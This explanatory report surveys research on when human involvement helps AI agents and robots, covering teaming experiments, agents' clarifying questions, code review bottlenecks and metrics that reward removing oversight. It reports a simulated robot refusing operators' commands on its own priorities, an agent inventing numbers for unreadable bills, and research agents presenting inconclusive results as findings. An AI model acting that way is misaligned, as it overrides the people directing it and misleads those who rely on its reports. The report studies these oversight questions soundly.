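The size of this benefit depends heavily on the settings. With the published values, a normal period of attention raises a robot to a tenth of its best performance. Ten robots that rise from zero to that level and fall back again together average half the output of one robot at its best, so extra attention can improve their performance a great deal. If a robot were already close to its best when the operator left it, halving the fleet would probably lower the total. Whetten and colleagues acknowledge that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their assumptions. They also left out errors and the losses from switching between robots, both of which would probably make a fully loaded operator perform worse.

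Results with real people suggest that overload can outweigh the value of extra robots, even if half capacity is not a general rule. In the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings, people with eight robots lost more robots than people with four, and collected few extra objects. People who review software written by AI agents can also become overloaded.

### A stronger player and a weaker team

Dividing work among people also has drawbacks, and replacing one of them with a machine can disrupt how they divide it. In Whetten and colleagues' experiment, one person in a pair often took the mines and the other the bombs, though nobody had told them how to divide the work. The more unequally a pair divided the mine-sweepers, the more mines it found (a correlation of 0.89, though probably from only eight pairs). The same kind of specialisation made no difference to the number of bombs found.

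Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied what happens when a machine joins people who have already learned to work together. They had 110 two-person teams play a Nintendo Switch cooking game in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams shared a kitchen as a "firm", so each player had to coordinate with a partner and avoid bumping into the other team. After six rounds, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in AI player, and the teams then played six more rounds.

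Playing individually, the AI player collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for the humans, and only 3% of the humans outperformed it. Yet in the first round after the change, teams with an AI member collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. Kogut told the Harvard Business Review that the gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last one. In total, the teams with an AI member collected about three fewer ingredients than the unchanged teams.

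A new human partner can also disrupt a team, so the researchers gave some firms new human players for comparison. Kogut says that only the AI player also disrupted the firm's other team, which was all human. That team's losses accounted for half of the firm's decline, which a study of only the AI player and its partner would have missed.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found more coordination failures after the change, and larger losses among teams with low or medium skill. Highly skilled players' teams collected slightly more with an AI partner than before. Kogut also points to motivation, since 84% of participants preferred their human teammates, and surveys suggested that people trusted the AI less and tried less hard. In this experiment, the effect of motivation is hard to separate from the difficulty of learning how a new partner moves. The AI player also could not explain itself. *The Cybernetic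 Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), a later field experiment with generative AI, found that people reported more positive emotions when they worked with an AI that communicates in language. This suggests that some of the loss of motivation may be avoidable.

Output per person can rise even when total output falls. If both teams in a firm collected 8% less, three people would be producing 92% of what four had produced, or about 23% more each. If the fourth person then does useful work elsewhere, the AI player may have been a good replacement even in its worst round.

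### When people do better by stepping back

The strongest result in favour of less involvement comes from a small experiment in 2009. In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz paired each of ten students with a simulated robot and asked them to imagine exploring a planet. The student had to find boxes around a room and solve the multiplication problems inside, which stood in for measuring rocks. The robot had to find a place with a good signal and transmit the results to a spacecraft within four minutes. Only the robot could detect the signal, and a run without a transmission counted as a failure.

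Each student did three runs with a robot that waited for orders and three with one that could act on its own initiative. The second robot calculated a priority for each of its goals by multiplying importance by urgency. The priority of obeying commands stayed the same, while the priorities of finding a signal and transmitting the data rose as time ran out. After 150 seconds the robot would start looking for a signal unprompted, and after 195 seconds it would start the transmission. It might therefore refuse a command that conflicted with these goals at any time in the last 90 seconds.

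| Average per student, over three runs | Robot waited for orders | Robot took the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems answered correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The students had the same amount of time with each robot, so successful missions per minute of human time more than tripled. The students may also have done their sums more accurately, although the evidence is marginal (p = 0.08). The second robot refused an order from nine of the ten students, yet they did not rate it as more disobedient than the first and tended to rate it as more cooperative. The sample was small, the experiment was a simulation, and a person in the next room typed in the students' spoken commands so that the robot would not mishear them. Refusing orders could also have done much more harm if the robot had misunderstood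 its situation. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to study such "incompetent autonomy" later.

Less involvement can also help when each command takes time to have its full effect. In a robot swarm, each robot follows simple rules and reacts mainly to its neighbours, so a command spreads gradually and the group needs time to settle. Suppose an operator tells 20 scattered robots to gather and then to travel north together. Gathering takes 40 seconds and the trip takes 120. If she waits for the robots to gather, they all arrive after 160 seconds. If she gives the second command after only ten seconds, five robots may still be too far from the others to receive it. She discovers this when the rest arrive and has to send those five separately, so the job takes 250 seconds.

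Swarm researchers call this effect neglect benevolence. An ordinary robot's performance falls, on average, as soon as the operator stops attending to it, but a swarm's may rise for a while first, so the operator can intervene too soon. Waiting helps as long as each extra second shortens the remaining work by more than a second. In the example, waiting another minute after the robots have gathered would only make the job a minute longer.

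The evidence for neglect benevolence comes mostly from mathematical models and simulated swarms, but operators of ordinary robots can also interfere too early. In Crandall and Cummings's experiment, people with only two robots kept changing their robots' routes. Spare capacity could do harm in a swarm if operators used it to give more commands, although Whetten and colleagues assumed in their simulation that it would always help.

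### What separates the two groups of findings

The results from Blocks World and the planet experiment seem to contradict each other, since in both an agent began to decide for itself what to do next. One difference is that the partners' work was more closely connected in Blocks World, where either partner could fetch any block and a good choice for the person depended on what the agent had just chosen. On the planet, the student could solve multiplication problems without knowing where the robot was. The cooking game resembles Blocks World in this respect, because four players moved around one kitchen.

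The partners also had different information. Only the planet robot could sense the signal, so it could often judge where to go better than the student giving it orders. In Blocks World, each partner knew only about the rooms it had visited, so they had to share what they knew to make good decisions. The planet robot also told the student that time was running out and that it needed to find a place to transmit, and it gave a reason when it refused an order. The level-4 agent, by contrast, reported nothing until the job was done.

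Neither experiment tested what happens when a robot fails and a person must take over. The planet robot's success doesn't contradict the findings on lost awareness, because each run lasted only four minutes and the robot worked properly. In the cooking game, the AI player's disadvantage had disappeared by the sixth round, so a longer experiment might have found no lasting loss. Operators' manual skills, however, are likely to decline further the longer they go unused.

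How much the explanations mattered is still unknown. Both studies increased autonomy, but Johnson and colleagues kept the agent silent, while Schermerhorn and Scheutz had the robot announce its plans. A direct test would give some people an agent that waits for orders and others an agent that acts on its own, with half the agents in each group announcing what they are about to do. If announcements removed most of the errors at level 4, designers could keep the agent's autonomy and add brief explanations. If the errors remained, the person would need some control over how the work was divided.

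## When does less human involvement lower the performance of AI agents?

The Blocks World agent did its own part perfectly but told its partner too little. AI agents often fail because the user has told them too little and they guess instead of asking. In other cases, the agent has the facts it needs but uses them badly. Researchers have tested both situations, mostly on software tasks. They have also studied what happens when agents write more code than people can check, and have found cases where human input made the results worse.

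### Tasks with something missing

To measure how much asking questions helps agents, researchers take a task that agents can already do, remove some of the instructions, and compare agents that can ask for the missing facts with agents that can't. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. They used GPT-4o to shorten each report, which removed details such as error messages and code samples. Some agents worked from the short version alone. Others also had to question a simulated user (also GPT-4o) that had the full report.

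Agents built on models from 2024 and 2025 fixed up to 74% more bugs when they asked questions, depending on the model. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, the highest share of any model tested, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on several kinds of work. The table covers the tasks that require an agent to choose and operate various software tools, and shows the share that the agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

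| Model | One detail missing, can't ask | One missing, can ask | Two missing, can't ask | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

With complete instructions, the first three models completed every task and the other two completed 87% and 93%, so most of the failures came from the missing details. Judging by the percentages, only 38 tasks lacked one detail and 62 lacked two, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Every model still did better when it could ask.

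Agents sometimes succeeded without asking because the sample deliberately included details that an agent could infer. Vague instructions can be worse than incomplete ones. Pu and colleagues found that when instructions used a phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently assumed they knew which file the user meant. An agent might notice the gap if the instructions mentioned no file at all.

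### Agents that don't ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues made their agents ask questions in the main experiment because most of them wouldn't otherwise have done so. In a separate test, they gave agents a mixture of full and shortened reports and let them choose whether to ask. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the shortened reports and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. When the instructions said that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions, so it would get a perfect score on any metric that counts questions against an agent.

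Agents find it even harder to notice a gap that appears only partway through a job. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five such gaps in each of 300 database and software tasks. For example, one task is to count the "quick" pit stops in a set of motor races, without being told how quick a stop has to be. The agents could ask a simulated human for help, but it answered only questions about the gaps.

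Four models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the software tasks when they were given all the facts. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the software tasks.

These results overstate how often agents would fail in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, and a single unanswered question could make an agent fail. An agent with an 80% chance of asking about each gap would ask about all four gaps in a task only 41% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them in database tasks and 35% in software tasks, while GPT-5.4 asked about 23% and 27%. Nearly half of both models' questions on the database tasks were irrelevant.

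A user can't avoid these interruptions by having the agent ask all its questions at the start. Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had to ask before looking at the database, and 61% when it didn't.

The newest models still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, reports that on tasks where the agent had to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%, although users often left requirements out of these tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% about something the user had already said.

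In the coding sessions of *SWE-Journey* (2026), most models asked questions in fewer than 20% of turns. Claude Opus 5 was one of two that asked often, and it passed more tests. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference came from asking.

*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that nearly all models asked fewer questions than their tasks required. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions with its "thinking" mode on than with it off, although thinking can improve the code itself.

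### What a question costs

None of these experiments measured how much time people spend helping an agent, because software simulated the user. A real user has to stop what she is doing, understand the question and perhaps look something up, while the agent waits. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions can make users lose confidence in an agent.

An agent can take less of the user's time by choosing its questions well. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that affect the task and that a user can answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. If each answer took two minutes, the user would spend about six minutes per task instead of ten. If a failed task took 40 minutes to repair, six minutes of questions would have to prevent failures in 15% of tasks to save as much time as they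 took, and ten minutes of questions would have to prevent failures in 25%.

In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, questions raised success by 11 to 42 percentage points. At the lower end of that range, even six minutes of questions might not be worth the user's time. (Their figures count the best of three attempts, so they are only a rough guide to a single attempt.)

Agents can also save the user time by looking for answers themselves before asking. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and averaged four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder, when made to ask questions, did so immediately and averaged six, some of them about details it could have found in the code. By one measure, the two models got about the same amount of information from the answers.

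The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. For *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), PricewaterhouseCoopers researchers gave four frontier models missing information at chosen points in over 6,000 runs. Information about the goal, such as what a report should contain, lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work. Information about inputs, such as which dataset to use, remained useful until about halfway. After that, any answer left the agent worse off than if it had never asked, presumably because it had already built on its guess and had too little time to start again.

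This creates a difficulty because the agents in HiL-Bench had to explore before they could find most of the gaps. An agent could first explore without changing anything, then ask its questions, and only then start to build. A user who gives instructions and comes back only at the end will usually be too late to help.

### Research without a supervisor

Asking a person a question helps an agent only if it lacks a fact, and some work fails for other reasons. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving inputs unlike those it received before. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days,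 $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and the open web to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing failing servers and compiling complete papers. They had human help only for practical matters such as passwords and a bug in the agent software. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale.

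The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents dismissed their most ambitious ideas after tests too small to be conclusive, and presented these negative results as findings. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also repeatedly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Being allowed to ask questions might not have helped them much, because they already had the relevant objections and treated the serious ones like the trivial ones. A supervisor who checked in after five hours might have helped in a minute by telling the agent that its dataset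 was too small to rule anything out.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed at their research without a supervisor, but the experiment can't show that a supervisor would have made them succeed, because no agent received guidance about the research. Apart from practical help, people only gave the agents an extra day and asked for more readable drafts, and the papers still failed.

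The result is also tentative, because the study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own way of answering each question. The study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent. But they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. That agent managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Their earlier agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had built and released an iPhone app by itself, so the difficulty seems to lie more in open-ended research than in long projects generally.

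### What the 68.7% figure compares

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, is widely quoted in favour of mixed teams. It recorded professionals and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a logo. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and an open-source agent running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. One agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills invented plausible numbers and entered them in a spreadsheet.

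The 68.7% comes from a demonstration with a data-analysis task that Manus had failed because it got stuck finding the files. After a person found them, Manus did the analysis correctly in 68.7% less time than a person working alone. The researchers chose this task because the agent had failed it alone. The figure doesn't measure how much more accurate mixed teams are, and it may leave out the time the person spent finding the files.

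The demonstration shows that a little help at the right step can turn a failure into a success. The study also suggests that handing over too much can slow people down. Professionals who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. But only about a quarter of the 48 human recordings involved AI, and a quarter of those involved handing over the whole task, so the slowdown figure is based on roughly three recordings. The people who handed over everything also tended to know less about the task, which could have slowed them down anyway.

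### When reviewers can't keep up

Checking takes a larger share of people's time when agents produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. By April 2026, the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI wrote about 90% of them, mostly with Claude Code and models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

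Some of this increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Individual changes didn't get smaller, as they might have if developers had been splitting up their work to meet the target.

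The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together, the shares and the rise in volume suggest that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests in total as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. A metric based on the share of changes merged without human review would have shown much less human involvement, even though reviewers were busier than before.

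Reduced review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. Also, nobody randomly assigned similar changes to human or automated review. The study is therefore good evidence that a company can produce more code with people writing less of it, but it can't show how many defects human reviewers would have caught in the changes they didn't review.

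Other evidence suggests that pull requests from the heaviest users of agents are the least likely to be reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. But among contributors they class as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) similarly reports that most pull requests made by a person with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review.

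A large increase in code doesn't necessarily bring an equally large increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared users of AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. More apps appeared in app stores, without a matching increase in downloads.

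Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both kinds of effort start at 1 and matter equally, the standard formula with this elasticity is:

output = (½ × AI effort^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI and human effort are weighted equally, doubling AI effort raises output by only 21%, and no increase in AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. Halving human effort lowers output by 39%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why a company that responds to better agents by cutting human effort could release less.

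The estimate describes how developers divided the work during the study. If agents learned to do the testing or prepare the releases, people could leave those steps to them without the same loss. Demirer and colleagues also infer the human bottleneck from the pattern of output, so their result can't show whether the missing effort is review, design or something else. If agents save their work in smaller pieces than people do, the 180% figure overstates how much more code the developers produced.

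### When human input adds nothing or does harm

Before agents became common, many experiments found that adding a person made an AI system's results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people and AI together did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came from decisions, such as judging whether an online review was fake. Combinations did better at creating content, but few of the experiments tested this, and the gain over the better of the two alone could have been due to chance.

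The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI did, adding a person tended to lower its results. For example, if an AI system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right and a person overrules it 12 times, those 12 must include at least seven of its ten mistakes for the total to improve.

The experiments mostly involved single decisions and systems from before 2024, so they don't settle whether people should help an agent with a long task. Later results with agents are mixed too. In travel-planning tests of collaborative effort scaling, GPT-4o did worse with a user than alone. Qwen 3 Coder fixed 52% of bugs when it had learned from the user where the relevant files were, and 55% when it hadn't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it often searched for the files even after being told where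 they were, which wasted the answer and some of its remaining turns.

In *PersonaCUABench*, runs in which the agent asked a question went better than other runs on the same task for four models and worse for five. This comparison is unreliable because agents ask more often when a task is hard for them. A good question also isn't always enough. On information tasks, agents that asked about a requirement the user had left out went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases, compared with 61% when they received the original request. On tasks that required an action, agents that asked such a question met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases.

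On those tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the action first, compared with 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. In the first case they mostly asked for confirmation, which is a form of oversight even when it doesn't change the result.

### What better agents will still need

In these studies, human involvement was worthwhile when the person had knowledge or abilities that the agent lacked, supplied them early, and worked with an agent that used them. The involvement also had to take less time than the failures it prevented would have taken. How long these conditions will last depends on the kind of help.

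Help with things that the agent could find out for itself is losing value fastest. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 38% of bugs without file locations from the user and 60% with them. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, fixed 61% without them and 67% with them. The advantage shrank from 22 percentage points to six, although the models chose when to ask, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic's staff may also be intervening less partly because they give less of this kind of help.

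Greater capability helps less when an agent lacks facts that only the user knows. When the instructions left out two details and the agents couldn't ask about them, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 39% of the tool-use tasks and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 36%, although Opus had a clear lead when the instructions were complete. A more capable model can't work out which of two plausible dates the user means if the files don't show it. It might learn the user's habits from earlier jobs, but someone still has to tell it when the finance department changes a tax rule.

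Research judgement is harder to forecast. Kirgis and colleagues got much worse papers from Opus 4.8 in trial runs without extended reasoning, so better reasoning seems to help. If agents come to judge experiments better than their supervisors do, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that supervisors' corrections will start to lower the quality of the research. This will happen sooner with some supervisors than with others, and a professor may still improve a project that a first-year student would make worse.

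Developers can also train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small, 32-billion-parameter model to ask about the gaps in a task without wasting questions. It then solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work.

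## How can low-involvement scores reward removing oversight?

A developer who reads an agent's database commands before they run usually finds nothing wrong. If her company scores the agent by how little it involves people, every check lowers the score, and the score doesn't count the harm she occasionally prevents. The company can therefore improve the score by dropping the check.

### What a review costs and saves

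Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to the online shop in a month, and someone spends 3 minutes reviewing each change before it goes live. Five of the changes contain a serious error, and each error takes six hours to fix once it has reached customers. The reviewer catches four of the five. For simplicity, assume that fixing an error during review takes no extra time.

| | Every change reviewed | No review |
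|---|---|---|
| Changes that nobody touched | 0% | 100% |
| Review time | 5 hours | 0 |
| Serious errors that reach customers | 1 | 5 |
| Time to put them right | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| Total human time | 11 hours | 30 hours |

Without review the agent has a perfect no-touch score, and the company is 19 hours worse off.

Review isn't always worth the time. It pays for itself when

share of tasks with a serious error × share of errors caught × hours per error > hours per review

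A 3-minute review takes 0.05 hours, so in this example reviewing saves time overall when more than 0.05 / (0.8 × 6), or about 1%, of tasks contain a serious error. (If fixing a caught error took an hour, the threshold would be 1.25%.) Once the agent makes a serious error in only one change out of 200, reviewing 100 changes still takes five hours but saves an average of only 2.4. The company should then stop reviewing, unless the errors are very damaging. With one serious error per 1,000 changes, review still saves time if an error causes more than 62.5 hours of work. Leaking the customer database could easily cause that much, and the leak couldn't be undone.

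The right amount of review depends on the error rate, which a no-touch score leaves out. Review is also one of the main ways to find out the error rate. A company that stops reviewing because its agent has become reliable may not notice when a new model or kind of task makes the agent less reliable.

Trying a month without review may not show whether review is needed either. If 5% of changes contain a serious error, there is a 36% chance that 20 changes in a row contain none. If a team skipped review for those 20 changes, its score would rise and nothing would go wrong. Even in the month with full review, 96 of the 100 reviews led to no correction, so a manager could easily mistake them for wasted time.

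Team productivity shows the loss if it includes the 30 hours of repairs. But suppose the errors overcharge customers, who spend those 30 hours on the phone to their banks. Dropping review then cuts the company's own time from five hours to zero, and its team productivity rises too, because the measure leaves out the customers' time.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Economists have studied a similar problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker whose job has several parts, some hard to measure. Their first example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that standardised exams test. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may let quality slip or take poor care of a shared machine.

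In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer can't see the effort, only imperfect signals of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on the signals. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise

expected bonus − personal cost of effort

The employer sets the bonus rates, knowing how the worker will respond, to maximise

value of the work − personal cost of effort − cost of risk

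The last term reflects the worker's dislike of uncertain income, which a bonus based on imperfect signals creates. For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the worker's cost of effort depends only on his total effort across tasks. An hour of machine maintenance is then as tiring as an hour of production, so a higher bonus for production draws effort away from maintenance.

They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure output well. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for the worker's attention, the weaker the case for rewarding the task that is easy to measure. They argue that this helps explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage.

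Oversight is also hard to measure, because a prevented error leaves little trace. But a bonus for low involvement would distort people's work more directly than a teacher's bonus for test scores does. The teacher isn't paid for encouraging curiosity, but doing so may still raise scores. Someone whose bonus depends on the share of changes left untouched loses money each time she reviews one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two remedies besides a fixed wage. Employers can restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them, for example by forbidding private business during office hours. They can also put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A company could judge the people who run its agents by output and pay separate reviewers a fixed wage. This would fit Baum and Laux's suggestion that someone outside the work should review it.

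The theory has some support from ordinary workplaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent representatives when sales performance was hard to measure. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating. None of this evidence concerns AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference.

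### Who can improve the score

Several groups can improve a low-involvement score, and each can do so with or without making the work better.

| Who | By improving the work | By removing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the agent | Make it more reliable | Let it take more actions without approval |
| Companies that use it | Give it jobs that suit it | Stop reviewing, or give each supervisor more agents |
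| Individual users | Write clearer instructions | Approve without reading |
| Developers who train the model | Reward correct work | Reward finishing without help |

There is good evidence that developers are removing approvals. Cursor has made Auto-review, which uses a small AI model to check actions before they run, the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak defend this partly on safety grounds, because after enough prompts "people stop reading carefully", and there is no evidence that Cursor made the change to improve a score. The model is more lenient when less is at stake, and it can open a file to see what a command would do. This is a real check, but an imperfect one. When Cursor ran the same case ten times, the model sometimes allowed the action six times and blocked it four, which staff took as a sign that its instructions were unclear. But a company that removed the prompts without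 replacing them would interrupt even fewer chats than Cursor does.

Companies also reduce review, though the evidence doesn't show that low-involvement scores cause it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell, but management had set a target for output, not for low involvement. The case is therefore closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's factory, where rewarding quantity draws workers' attention away from quality.

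For individual users, Gomes and McPeak's remark about careless reading fits common experience, but they give no measurements. Automatic approval is better documented. However, the experienced Claude Code users who favour it also interrupt the agent more often, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention.

The effect on training is the least certain. Suppose developers give a model one point for each task that passes its tests and deduct 0.2 points for each question it asks. The model is unsure which of two tax rules applies, and its best guess is right 70% of the time. If it asks, it gets the rule right and earns 0.8 points. If it guesses and the tests catch every mistake, it averages 0.7 points, so training favours asking. But if the tests miss half of the wrong guesses, guessing averages 0.85 points, and training favours guessing even though 30% of the guesses are wrong.

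This calculation isn't based on observing how any company trains its models. Trinh and colleagues showed that training can make a model ask better questions, so a different reward could presumably make it ask too few. It is well established that many agents rarely ask questions, but the experiments don't show which part of their training is responsible.

### California's disengagement reports

For more than a decade, California published a low-involvement score for self-driving cars. Test cars usually had a safety driver who could take over from the software. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safety required it, according to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*.

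California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) describes rules that, from 2014, required every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements once a year, along with its autonomous mileage and the circumstances and location of each event. The rules did not cover simulation, private roads, testing in other states or simpler driver-assistance systems. They also did not cover cars in service under a deployment permit, so a company could stop reporting disengagements for its commercial service just as it began to rely on that service.

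Companies soon used the figures as evidence of progress. Google reported that the distance its cars drove per disengagement rose from 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later. Consumer Watchdog, a non-profit, thought the number of disengagements showed why the cars still needed licensed drivers.

Journalists used the reports to compare companies. The Drive's *California reports highlight autonomous cars shortcomings* gives Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, the lowest disengagement rate for 2017, with 63 in 352,545 miles. Two years later, Claims Journal (2020) reported that cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise had needed less human help than before, with averages of 13,219 and 12,221 miles per disengagement. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, gives the 2019 figures for these and other companies:

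| Company | Autonomous miles in California | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 12.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | About 110 | 0.076 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 38.8 |

Tesla ranks first because it drove one car along one 12.2-mile route to record a demonstration. Under the statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI drafts, 12.2 miles without a disengagement can't rule out a rate of about one every four miles. Baidu's six disengagements are also too few to show that its cars needed less help than Waymo's. Aurora attributed a quarter of its disengagements to one software fault that it had since addressed.

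The companies also drove on different roads. Zoox had about seven times Waymo's disengagement rate, but it drove mostly in busy downtown San Francisco, while Waymo's California testing was mainly around its offices in suburban Mountain View. Most of Waymo's fleet was in Arizona, where its disengagements didn't count.

### Critics and safety drivers

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, told Hawkins that comparing companies by these rates "creates perverse incentives". He said he could look good by registering in California and never testing there, and even better by driving a lot of easy freeway miles in the state and doing his real testing elsewhere. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, objected that companies had wide discretion over when to disengage. He wanted every company to pass a standard performance test before using public roads.

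The companies also disliked the disengagement reports. Waymo said that the rate "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service, and Aurora called the reports "misguided". Aurora had a reason to object because its rate was poor, but Waymo and Cruise had two of the best rates. The DMV agreed that nobody should use the reports to compare companies or draw broad conclusions about their technology.

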